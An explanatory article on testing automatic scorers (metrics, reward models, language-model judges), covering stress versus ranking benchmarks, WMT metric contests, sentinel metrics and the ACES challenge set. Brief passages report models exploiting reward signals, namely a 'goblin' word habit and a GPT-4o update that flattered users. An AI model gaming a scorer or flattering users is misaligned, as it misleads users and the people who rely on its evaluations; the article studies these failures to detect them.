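# Benchmarks for finding failures in automatic scorers, and how they differ from benchmarks for ranking models

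## What it means to test a scorer

A scorer is any automatic procedure that grades the output of another system. The simplest scorers are formulas. BLEU, long a standard way to grade machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human translator's version. Trained metrics are neural networks that learn from human ratings to predict the rating a new translation would get. A detector checks one property, such as whether a summary contains a claim that its source document does not support. A reward model gives each output a number for its quality, which developers use to pick the best of several outputs or to train other models. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade an answer or to choose the better of two.

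Scorers have replaced much human grading because human grading is costly and hard to scale, according to Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) counts hundreds of documented production systems that now use judges alone among the types of scorer. Silva and colleagues list judges' biases towards long answers, answers in a particular position, and the outputs of models similar to the judge.

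When a scorer is used in training, its systematic errors affect the model's behavior as well as its reported results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The model therefore learns to produce whatever the scorer overrates.

The scorer therefore needs its own test, called meta-evaluation, which checks it against answers that deserve more trust than it does. These trusted answers are called gold labels. They may come from an expert, a majority of several annotators, an answer key, or the way the tester built the item. Gold labels can still be unreliable. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from four decades and found recurring complaints about labelling errors,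 annotators of uneven expertise, and items on which reasonable people disagree. Label noise is the share of gold labels that are wrong or open to dispute, and it limits the score that even a faultless scorer could reach.

Many of the tests use contrastive pairs, which are two outputs for the same input, one of which the tester knows is better. The scorer passes if it gives the better output the higher score. For example, suppose a leaflet gives the dose of a drug as 15 mg. One translation has 15 mg, and the other is identical except that it has 50 mg. The tester doesn't need to decide how many points out of 100 either translation deserves, so the format works for scorers that use quite different scales.

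A score on such pairs means little without its chance baseline, the score from random guessing, which is 50% for pairs and 25% for picking the best of four answers. A scorer that orders 60% of pairs correctly is therefore much closer to random guessing than to competent grading. A scorer that orders only 10% correctly does worse than guessing because something in the worse outputs reliably earns them the higher score.

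### Ranking models, ranking scorers, finding failures

"Evaluation" here can mean three different exercises, all involving scorers, outputs and scores. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where research groups enter their systems for comparison each year, runs all three.

A benchmark for ranking models tests the models and uses the scorer only as an instrument. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), for example, ranks the year's translation systems in 32 language pairs, for most pairs by combining several trained metrics with two language-model judges. It does not check these scorers. The organisers warned that the ranking might favour systems that use a scorer to choose among candidate translations, and some entrants had trained against one of the judges. Human ratings would replace the automatic ones, but the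 budget covered only about 18 systems per language pair. The organisers chose those systems partly by their automatic scores, and the automatic rank stood as the official result for the rest.

A second exercise ranks the scorers. The tester runs each scorer on a fixed collection of outputs that people have already rated, then compares its ratings with the human ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the general form of this comparison as a function that takes all the pairs of human and scorer ratings and returns one number per scorer, with larger numbers being better. Correlation with human ratings is a common choice. The outputs are whatever the competing systems produced on ordinary text, so this is a ranking benchmark like the contest between translation systems, and both aim to get the order right on typical cases.

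A stress benchmark instead aims to find where a scorer fails, so it uses cases where failure is likely or harmful. The 2025 WMT evaluation task ran scorers on outputs from the general translation contest and on "challenge sets" that the organisers and other researchers had built to find such failures. Elsewhere on its site, WMT (2025) explains that translation systems also need special test suites, because serious flaws can get "hidden in the average" on generic test sets. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) altered texts in controlled ways and recorded how the judges' reliability changed. Formatting changes reduced reliability more than paraphrases that kept the meaning. A single average would have hidden this difference, which matters because language models format their answers differently.

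Software engineers have long made the same distinction. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in service. He compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor makes the learner repeat the hard manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test. According to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), the two differ in whether the test cases come from the operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs in actual use. The same paper cautions that testing on ordinary usage sometimes finds more faults than testing on hard cases.

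### Common cases and rare ones

Sort the cases a scorer meets into kinds, and number the kinds k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let p_k be the share of ordinary cases that belong to kind k, and e_k the rate at which the scorer fails on that kind. Then

overall error = p_1 × e_1 + p_2 × e_2 + p_3 × e_3 + …

or, in short, the sum over k of p_k × e_k. The decomposition is old. *STADS* (2018) describes its use in the theory of partition testing, where a program's possible inputs fall into subdomains, each with its own probability of exposing an error.

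A ranking benchmark of scorers estimates the sum. Its maker samples cases as they occur, so each kind appears in proportion to its frequency, and nobody has to know what the kinds are. A stress benchmark estimates each e_k separately. Its maker chooses one kind, such as translations with a changed number, collects enough cases of it, and measures the scorer's failure rate on them. Calculating the sum from these rates also requires knowing how common each kind is (p_k), which can't be estimated from a collection of deliberately hard cases.

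Two scorers can have similar error rates on ordinary outputs but very different error rates on outputs with a particular flaw. Suppose the flaw appears in 1% of ordinary outputs. Scorer A is wrong on every output with the flaw and on 10% of the rest, while scorer B is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the flaw is present. Across all ordinary outputs, A's error rate is 10.9% and B's is 10%.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
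|---|---|---|
| Error on outputs with the flaw | 100% | 10% |
| Error on all other outputs | 10% | 10% |
| Overall error, flaw in 1% of outputs | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| Correct on 200 pairs that all carry the flaw | 0% | about 90% |
| Overall error, flaw in 40% of outputs | 46% | 10% |

On ordinary data A's error is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 10% = 10.9%, only 0.9 points higher than B's. A test with 1,000 ordinary items, about ten of which carry the flaw, measures an error rate near 10% to within about ±1.9 points (the usual 95% interval), which is too imprecise to detect the gap reliably. Running both scorers on the same items helps only if they tend to make the same mistakes elsewhere. If their other errors are independent, it takes roughly 9,000 items before a gap of 0.9 points equals its own margin of error. But 200 contrastive pairs in which the worse output carries the flaw are enough to distinguish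 the scorers, because A gets none of them right and B gets about 90%, give or take four points.

A flaw this rare hardly matters to someone who uses A only to grade ordinary outputs. Zhao makes the corresponding point about software with an old study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure once in 5,000 years on average. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. The number of failure modes found in a scorer is therefore not evidence of how well it grades ordinary outputs.

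The comparison with IBM's software fails once somebody optimises against the scorer. Customers don't look for the input that triggers a 5,000-year bug, but selecting or training on a scorer's ratings is in effect a search for whatever the scorer overrates. Suppose that 1% of a model's raw outputs have a flaw, and that A rates any flawed output above any sound one. If a developer generates 50 candidate answers to each question and keeps the one A rates highest, a flawed answer is kept whenever at least one of the 50 has the flaw. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^50, so the flaw appears in about 40% of the chosen answers, even without any training. A's error on those answers is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 10% = 46%. It has risen only because selection changed the p_k, since the e_k are the same as before. B has no special weakness for the flaw, so its error stays at 10%.

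OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and kept rising with later models. The company traced this to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. Researchers compared the rewards for outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs on the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to give higher rewards to the outputs with those words. This comparison was in effect a small stress test of the reward signal, though it came after several models had already learned the habit. The habit had also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where the signal had never applied.

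In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's general evaluations had looked good, and a trial with a small number of users had gone well, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI believes that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem, since such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The tests that failed here were mostly tests of the model, but a scorer can also have a good average and still fail on one kind of case that nobody has measured separately.

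The frequencies p_k also differ from one user to the next. A hospital that translates prescriptions encounters changed numbers more often, and with worse consequences, than a travel agency does. If the frequencies are known, they can be used to combine the failure rates on each kind of input into an overall rate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), on teams of language models, estimates the frequencies from usage logs and assesses failure on each kind of input separately. Zhao mentions a related remedy called importance sampling, in which the tester draws failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then reduces their weight to compensate.

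Rankings of scorers also depend on the mix of cases. In the example, A beats a scorer that errs 12% of the time on everything if fewer than about 2.2% of outputs carry the flaw, and loses to it if more do. Similarly, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a benchmark for language models can distort the gap between two models, or even reverse their order, if its mix of easy and hard questions differs from the intended mix. In *Reliability without Validity*, the 21 judges moved by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. Different mixes of cases may not fully explain these shifts, since benchmarks also differ in where their labels come from, but shifts that large make it hard to call a judge the best without saying what it is best for.

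### When a scorer's errors change a ranking

A scorer can be wrong quite often and still put models in the right order. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work this out for a judge that marks each answer correct or incorrect. Let θ be the share of a model's answers that really are correct, q1 the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q0 the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The judge accepts the correct answers at rate q1 and lets the incorrect ones through at rate 1 − q0, so the model's expected score is q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ), which rearranges to

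expected score = (q0 + q1 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0).

This is a straight line in θ, and it rises whenever q0 + q1 is greater than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance. If q0 and q1 are then the same for every model, a better model gets a higher expected score. For example, with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, a model with 50% of its answers correct has an expected score of 60%, and one with 70% correct has an expected score of 72%. Both scores are wrong, but the order is right. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, so the tester needs more items to detect it.

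All of this assumes that the error rates are the same for every model, and often they are not. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate according to the key, but 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate according to the two judges' raw verdicts, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. The ranking reversed because the judges were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when marking Gemma. The quantity q0 + q1 − 1, the slope of the line above, was 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's, which is barely better than random. Fiedler also tried a standard correction that assumed the judges' error rates were the same for both models,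 and it increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind.

The direction of a scorer's errors can matter more than their number. *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 300 comparisons between two systems, in which human raters gave each system 100 wins and called the other 100 comparisons draws. One scorer makes ten mistakes, each turning a win for the second system into a win for the first, so the result is 110 wins to 90. Another makes twenty mistakes, but with ten in each direction they cancel out, and the result is 100 to 100, the same as the human one.

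A scorer can rank high among scorers and still have this problem. XCOMET was the best metric in WMT's 2023 contest for scorers. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) examined what its scores meant for individual systems translating from Chinese to English. The human ratings they compared it with fall further below zero as errors increase. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the system that people ranked first, but −10.2 for the system they ranked last. That last system rose from fifteenth place to twelfth under XCOMET. The researchers say a metric should measure every system on the same scale.

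The formula suggests one way this happens, since each model has its own p_k. If one model produces long answers more often than its rivals, a scorer that overrates length will favour that model. If all the models produce them equally often, the bias raises every score without changing the order. A failure mode found by a stress benchmark can therefore distort rankings too when the models being compared differ in how often they produce that kind of case, especially if one of them was trained against the scorer.

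### What to ask of a stress benchmark

A low score on a stress benchmark sometimes means that the scorer is bad, but judging this requires knowing how the benchmark's makers chose the cases. Their choice determines which e_k the score estimates, and it can also determine the result in advance. If they kept only items on which a particular scorer had already failed, that scorer's low score is not a new finding. Dhar and colleagues conclude from the literature that typical and adversarial cases are both useful, and that the choice between them must depend on the purpose of the test.

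The source of the gold labels also matters, because answer keys, expert panels and deliberately planted errors lead to different kinds of labeling mistakes. When a scorer disagrees with a gold label, the label may be wrong. This risk is greatest on hard cases, because the subtleties that mislead a scorer tend to mislead tired annotators too.

A scorer can get a low score on a test because the cases are difficult, but also because the labels are bad or because nobody could do the task. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey of how researchers examine language systems, suggested comparing a system's score with what people achieve on the same items. It also noted that whether a system ought to do well on specially chosen cases depends on one's goals. If careful people reach 95% on a set of pairs and a scorer reaches 55%, the scorer is very probably at fault. If the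 people reach only 60%, the scorer's 55% is little evidence of a flaw in the scorer.

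## Translation metrics ranked by agreement with people, and the defective metrics that tested the ranking

In machine translation, a scorer is usually called a "metric". WMT has run a contest for metrics every year since 2007, according to *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020). A dozen or more translation systems translate the same source texts, and the organisers compare the metrics' scores with human ratings at two levels. At the segment level (a segment is a sentence or a short paragraph), a good metric separates better translations from worse ones. At the system level, the organisers combine the scores of each system's translations, usually by averaging, and a good metric ranks the systems in the same order as people do.

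*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the way people rate translations has changed. In the early contests, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence. Later they rated each translation separately on a scale from 0 to 100, and then they moved to marking individual errors under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), where a minor error generally deducts one point and a major error five. Both later methods gave each translation its own score, so the organisers could compare translations of different sentences, which the rankings had not allowed.

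### Agreement, and how one bad system can inflate it

Suppose four systems have these average scores, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 72 |
| C | 78 | 74 |
| D | 40 | 30 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the metric picks the same winner as people. Four systems make six pairs. The metric agrees with people on only the three pairs that include D, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

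Pearson correlation also takes the size of the gaps into account. Write h and m for a system's human and metric scores, and H and M for the averages of those scores over all systems. Then

r = sum of (h − H)(m − M) / √[sum of (h − H)² × sum of (m − M)²].

The result runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the metric scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against the human ones. Here r is 0.99, which is close to perfect, but D alone contributes 945 of the 1,252 points in the numerator. Without D the correlation is −1, because the metric ranks the three good systems in reverse order.

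Mathur and colleagues found less tidy versions of this in the 2019 contest. The English-to-German task had 22 systems, two of them far worse than the rest. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with its source, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings when all 22 were included, but −0.01 without the two outliers. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81, while that of ESIM, a trained metric, fell only from 0.99 to 0.93, so the outliers had also hidden most of the difference between the weaker metric and the stronger one.

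To find outliers, they took each system's distance from the median human rating, divided it by 1.483 times the median of those distances, and removed any system whose result was above 2.5. (In the example, D's result is about 13 and the others' are at most 1.) They used only the human ratings for this, so that no system would be removed because a metric and people strongly disagreed about it. Such disagreement is evidence against the metric. Removing outliers can still hide a metric's mistakes. In Gujarati to English, most metrics overrated one poor system, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. They therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

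The same data had raised concern that metrics stop working on the best systems, because correlations with human scores often fell when the organisers kept only the top few. Mathur and colleagues computed correlations for each group of four neighbouring systems in the ranking and found them unstable throughout. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 on the top four. Samples this small can't show whether metrics do worse on strong systems.

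WMT used pairwise accuracy at the system level from 2021 to 2023. It limits the influence of an outlier, though all three pairs that the metric in the example ranked correctly included D. The 2024 and 2025 contests used soft pairwise accuracy, which also considers how strongly the human ratings and the metric's scores favor one system over the other. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value for the claim that one system is better, and a test on the metric's scores gives another. The metric's credit for the pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. If the human ratings give 0.01 and the metric's scores give 0.02, the credit is 0.99. If the metric's scores give 0.45, it is 0.56. A metric therefore loses little credit for ranking a near-tie the wrong way round.

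### Three metrics without the information they needed

At the segment level, WMT's organisers could pool all the translations, or group them by system or by source text and average the correlations from each group. They pooled in 2021 because they thought grouping gave only a partial picture. They tried all three methods in 2022 and returned to pooling for the Pearson correlation in 2023.

Perrella and colleagues suspected that pooling helped metrics that had learned the wrong thing. To test this, they built three metrics that lacked essential information, which they called sentinels, and entered them in the 2023 ranking. The first received only the translation to be scored (the "candidate"), so it could judge whether the translation was fluent but not whether it meant the same as the source. The second received only the source text and the third only the reference (the human translator's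 version), so neither had access to the translation it was scoring.

In other respects the sentinels resembled real trained metrics. Each used XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual language model, and a small neural network that converted the model's representation of the text into a score. Training minimised the squared difference between that score and the human rating. It made one pass over the 0-to-100 ratings from WMT's 2017 to 2020 contests, then one pass over MQM ratings from 2022 or earlier.

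The official segment-level ranking for 2023 averaged six results: a pooled Pearson correlation and a form of pairwise accuracy for each of three language pairs. The candidate-only sentinel came tenth with an average of 0.626, slightly ahead of COMET and BLEURT-20, two established trained metrics that had access to the reference and both scored 0.622. The sentinel should have scored well below them, because its scores can't reflect whether a fluent sentence is a translation of the source at all.

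The source-only sentinel came 32nd of 35 in that overall ranking because the pairwise accuracy compared only translations of the same source. It did well on the pooled correlations, especially for Chinese to English. The table gives correlations with human ratings for that language pair, with ranks in brackets. Metrics can share a rank if the difference between them isn't statistically significant.

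| Metric | All translations pooled | Grouped by source text |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 (1) | 0.421 (2) |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.580 (3) | 0.201 (11) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 (4) | 0.000 (14, last) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 (5) | 0.000 (14, last) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 (7) | 0.434 (1) |
| COMET | 0.396 (9) | 0.364 (4) |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.378 (10) | 0.371 (4) |
| chrF | 0.063 (21) | 0.263 (8) |

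The source-only sentinel's last place is weak evidence by itself, because the sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score, so a comparison within one text has to give it zero. The other results are better evidence. By correlation alone, the candidate-only sentinel dropped from 5th of 35 to 30th. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors and was not trained on human ratings, rose from behind all three sentinels to joint first. The correlation of chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, quadrupled. So pooling had helped the metrics trained to imitate annotators and hurt the rest. Grouping by system did not solve the problem. It put the source-only sentinel third, because each system translates many different texts.

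### Why pooling favours a guess at difficulty

Most systems make more mistakes on texts that are hard to translate, so human ratings tend to be lower for all the translations of a hard text than for those of an easy one. Suppose two systems each translate one easy text and one hard text, and two imaginary metrics score the results. The difficulty guesser bases its scores only on the source text. The careful comparer always gives the better translation of a text the higher score, but it has no information about which texts are hard.

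| Translation | Human rating | Difficulty guesser | Careful comparer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy text, system 1 | 95 | 92 | 80 |
| Easy text, system 2 | 90 | 92 | 70 |
| Hard text, system 1 | 60 | 58 | 80 |
| Hard text, system 2 | 55 | 58 | 70 |
| Pooled correlation | | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Correlation within each text | | 0 | 1 |

The human ratings differ by only 5 points between the two translations of a text, but by 35 points between texts. Almost all the variation in the pooled ratings therefore comes from the difficulty of the texts, which a metric can predict without using the translations. Grouping the ratings by source text removes this variation.

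The imbalance is worse with real data. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) proves that a Pearson correlation on raw scores equals the correlation on the differences between all pairs of scores. If 15 systems translate 1,000 texts, fewer than one pair in a thousand consists of two translations of the same text. Nearly all of a pooled correlation therefore comes from comparing translations of different texts, such as a headline and a paragraph from a contract.

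The source-only sentinel did learn something about how hard a text is to translate. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) found it to be the best of the trained estimators of difficulty, and also retrained it on newer data. But what it learned may be fairly crude. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), a language model trained to rewrite texts so that the sentinel would rate them as hard soon began producing single, very long sentences, while models trained the same way against COMET's scores did not.

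Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that grouping no longer tests whether a metric can tell good translations from bad ones in absolute terms. A publisher that sends every translation scoring below some threshold to a human editor needs that ability, and a sound guess about difficulty helps. Each correlation also rests on very few points, one for each system. If all the translations of a sentence are perfect except one with a trivial slip, that one becomes an extreme outlier within its group.

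### What a defective metric can prove

A metric that never receives the translation can't score it reliably, yet the ranking procedure placed one, the source-only sentinel, above COMET. This proves that the procedure was faulty, whatever the true order of the real metrics. The source-only sentinel is clearer evidence of the fault than the candidate-only one, which can legitimately draw on the translation's fluency.

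Perrella and colleagues suspected that the winning metrics used the same shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores for Chinese to English correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's scores (0.750) than with human ratings (0.650), and the three other metrics that beat all the sentinels showed the same pattern. The researchers point out that these metrics resemble the sentinels in design and training data, which probably explains part of the correlation.

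Correlation with the sentinel alone can't distinguish a metric that measures translation quality well from one that estimates the difficulty of the text. Translations of hard texts really are worse, so even an error-free metric would agree with the sentinel to some degree. The human ratings had a correlation of 0.540 with it. Random inconsistency among annotators lowers that figure, so an error-free metric would have a higher correlation. If about half the variation in the human ratings were noise of this kind, such a metric would reach 0.75, the same as XCOMET-Ensemble.

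The evidence on length is more direct. XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored a translation longer than 400 characters above 0.9, though annotators rated many of those translations as perfect or nearly so. Longer translations do contain more errors on average, so it is hard to tell whether the metric is biased against length or accurately expects more errors. Perrella and colleagues conclude that detecting such biases may require purpose-built datasets. These would need to vary one property while holding the rest fixed, as challenge sets such as ACES do with single known errors. XCOMET-Ensemble may have learned shortcuts, but it also ranked second when translations were compared only with others of the same source, where guessing how hard the source is to translate doesn't help.

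### A metric that improved when its makers added noise

The pairwise accuracy in the 2023 ranking counts a metric as correct on a pair that people tied only if the metric ties it too. The source-only sentinel, which ties every pair within a text, therefore scored 24% for Chinese to English, the share of pairs that people had tied. Human ratings contain many ties because good systems often produce equally good translations, but a metric that outputs long decimals almost never gives two translations the same score. The organisers therefore used tie calibration, which counts score differences below a threshold as ties. For each metric, they chose the threshold that gave it the highest accuracy on the test data.

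This suits metrics with fine-grained scores, since a small change in the threshold only slightly changes the number of ties. GEMBA-MQM adds up whole-number penalties for errors, so many of its scores are identical, and no threshold can separate them. Perrella and colleagues made another sentinel by adding tiny random noise to GEMBA-MQM's scores. The noise broke ties at random but was too small to reverse any real preference, so it could not have made the metric better at evaluating translations. But the noisy version did significantly better whenever the share of human ties was low. On a version of the test data without any human ties, the noisy version would have ranked second and the original second to last.

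Choosing the threshold on separate data does not solve this. Metrics with fine-grained scores then gain if the share of ties is similar in the separate data and the test data, and lose if it isn't. In WMT's test sets, that share ranged from 15% to 53%. The researchers preferred separate data as the less unfair option, but had no fully fair method.

### How low should a fluency-only metric rank?

WMT included the three sentinels in its 2024 contest, and other researchers began using them to judge new measures of agreement. Dilanni and Deutsch proposed one such measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson. Like grouping, it uses the differences between translations of the same source, but it combines the differences from all sources into a single correlation. A trivial error in an otherwise perfect group of translations therefore counts for little, because the same correlation includes large errors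 from other groups.

On the 2024 English-to-German data, pooled Pearson correlation ranked the source-only sentinel 13th of 26 metrics. The new measure and tie-calibrated accuracy both ranked it last, but the accuracy measure ranked the candidate-only sentinel sixth, while the new measure ranked it 16th. Dilanni and Deutsch attribute that gap to small errors. In their tests, the accuracy measure depended more on the number of errors of a given type, while the new measure depended more on how heavily annotators penalised each one. Fluency errors are often numerous and minor. On the 2023 English-to-German data, the new measure ranked two repeat rounds of human annotation first and second, while the accuracy measure ranked them fifth and eighth. A known weakness of the new measure is that a single extreme score can distort it.

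They chose their measure partly because it ranks sentinels low, but nobody knows how low the candidate-only sentinel should rank, because fluency is part of quality and can be judged from the translation alone. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the right rank depends on which translation systems are being compared. The paper divides MQM errors into adequacy errors, where the meaning is wrong, and fluency errors, where the language is wrong or unnatural. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, depending on the dataset, one system was better in adequacy and the other in fluency, so no metric with a single score can agree with both rankings.

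The overall human rating is roughly the sum of the penalties for adequacy and fluency, so the one that varies more between systems largely determines their ranking. In five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024, the average variance between systems was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. The overall ranking agreed with the adequacy ranking on 96% of pairs and with the fluency ranking on 76%. WMT's method therefore favoured metrics sensitive to meaning, partly because annotators penalise errors of meaning more heavily and partly because the chosen systems differed more in adequacy. If all the systems conveyed the meaning well, the same method would favour fluency metrics, even with the same metrics and annotators.

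Shayegh and colleagues removed the part due to the choice of systems by adding artificial systems to the data. In a follow-up, *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) dispute this approach. They argue that an imbalance is a fault only if it departs from the true population of translation systems, which nobody knows, and that the artificial systems were unlike real ones. They keep the real systems and weight them as equally as possible while bringing adequacy's share of the combined variance to a value the user chooses. With equal weights, the variances reported in 2025 put that share between about 0.69 and 0.88. The new method seems more honest because it makes a hidden choice visible. It also means that no one rank is correct for the candidate-only sentinel.

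### Ranking metrics by the annotation they save

All these measures assess how well a metric could replace human raters. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* considers a different use, in which people rate some of the translations and the metric supplements their ratings. Suppose a metric scores two systems on thousands of texts and puts the first ahead by 3 points. People rate a small sample of similar texts, on which the metric overstates the first system's lead by 2 points on average. Subtracting this error gives an estimated lead of 1 point. The estimate is unbiased even if the metric is badly biased, and it varies less than an estimate from the human sample alone. A tunable weight on the metric's scores keeps a poor metric from making the estimate worse.

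The amount of human annotation a metric saves when comparing two systems depends on r, the correlation across texts between the difference in the systems' human ratings and the difference in their metric scores. When the metric has scored many more texts than people have rated, the fraction saved is about r², so a correlation of 0.63 saves roughly 40%. The proposed measure, the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, is the average of r² over all pairs of systems.

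A source-only metric gives both systems the same score on every text, so it saves nothing and could not have ranked well under this measure. The measure also distinguishes metrics well, finding significant differences between 500 of 595 pairs on Japanese-to-English data from 2023, compared with 338 for soft pairwise accuracy. But squaring r discards its sign, so a metric that consistently preferred worse translations could rank near the top. This does no harm when human ratings correct the result, but a system trained on that metric's scores would learn to translate worse. The paper warns against reading the ratio as a measure of agreement. In one of its experiments, intervals calculated from GEMBA's scores alone should have contained the true difference 95% of the time but did so only about 30% of the time.

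### The 2025 contest

By 2025, WMT had adopted candidate-only and source-only sentinels as official baselines, to expose evaluations that are too easy or that metrics can do well on by using shortcuts (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The organisers compared translations only within the same source, as Perrella and colleagues had recommended, but kept tie calibration. They also used a source-only difficulty estimator to select hard texts for the contest.

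Lavie and colleagues report that the sentinels ranked low throughout, as they should. This is true of the source-only sentinel. On the 14 language pairs with reference translations, it scored 0.509 at the system level, close to guessing, and 0.193 at the segment level, above only one other metric. The candidate-only sentinel did better than they suggest. Its segment-level score of 0.494 was higher than that of COMETKiwi, a trained metric that uses both the source and the translation, and higher than the scores of all 12 general-purpose language models that the organisers prompted as judges. The best of these at the segment level, GPT-4.1, scored 0.489. At the system level, GPT-4.1 had the top score of 0.849, while the sentinel scored 0.572. Tie calibration may explain some of this, since prompted models tend to repeat the same round scores, but the organisers did not test that.

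YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three places at the segment level. All three compare a translation with the reference and are not trained on human ratings. Trained metrics had led for years, so the organisers called this surprising, and they could not fully explain it. They mention harder and longer texts, fewer texts per language and a wider range of languages as possible reasons.

The organisers did identify one distortion at the system level. Some translation systems had been trained to score well on metrics, including COMET. When the organisers left out every system likely to have been trained this way, COMET's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The candidate-only sentinel's agreement rose the most, from 0.572 to 0.684, although it is unlikely that anyone had trained a system against it. A plausible explanation is that systems tuned for COMET and related metrics had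 acquired some quality, visible in the translation alone, that the sentinel also overrates. This bears on whether real metrics share the sentinels' shortcuts, which the 2024 experiment left open, but the result is only suggestive because leaving out systems also changes the mix being ranked.

A metric could rank high and still be poor at identifying very bad translations. Some systems had translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, for example writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task asked for Cyrillic. The organisers tested how well each metric identified translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. They used an F1 score, which is high only if a metric finds most of the bad cases and raises few false alarms. For English to Serbian, a second human annotator scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and COMET 42%. chrF, which was second in the segment-level ranking, scored 17%.

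For the first task of this year's contest, WMT (2026) asked entrants to find each error in a translation and label it minor or major. Unless entrants opted out, the organisers converted these labels into an overall score for the translation.

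## Translation pairs with one known error: the ACES challenge set

ACES, the Translation Accuracy Challenge Set, tests metrics on one kind of error at a time. This shows which errors a metric misses, which its rank in the WMT contest doesn't. The set has 36,476 items in 146 language pairs and covers 68 kinds of error. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou describe in *ACES* (2022) how they built it for that year's contest. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (2025), a journal article by Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, reports how 47 metrics from the 2022 and 2023 contests did on it.

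Each item is a contrastive pair of translations, one good and one with a known error, along with the source sentence and a reference translation. Reference-free metrics use only the source and the translation being scored.

Most of the error types in ACES come from the accuracy branch of MQM, the hierarchical scheme WMT's annotators use to mark errors. ACES adds two classes, translations that conflict with real-world knowledge and translations in the wrong language. It focuses on accuracy because current systems produce fluent text and because an error in meaning can be dangerous in medicine or law. Punctuation errors are the only fluency errors in the set.

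Using a taxonomy avoids circular selection, which means testing scorers on cases chosen because those same scorers got them wrong. Amrhein and colleagues kept items that existing metrics got right, so that developers would notice if a new metric did worse on them. However, a taxonomy contains only errors that somebody has already named. The number of items per category also depends on which datasets the makers could adapt. There are 24,457 mistranslations but only 100 items where the system translated something it should have left alone, such as a song title.

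### A month, a baker and a murder

In one of the simplest items, a Portuguese sentence mentions a petition that protesters will present in November. The good translation abbreviates the month to "Nov." and the incorrect one changes it to "August", so neither matches the reference translation exactly. A script made such items for 70 language pairs by editing machine translations, and discarded any sentence whose month did not also appear in the reference.

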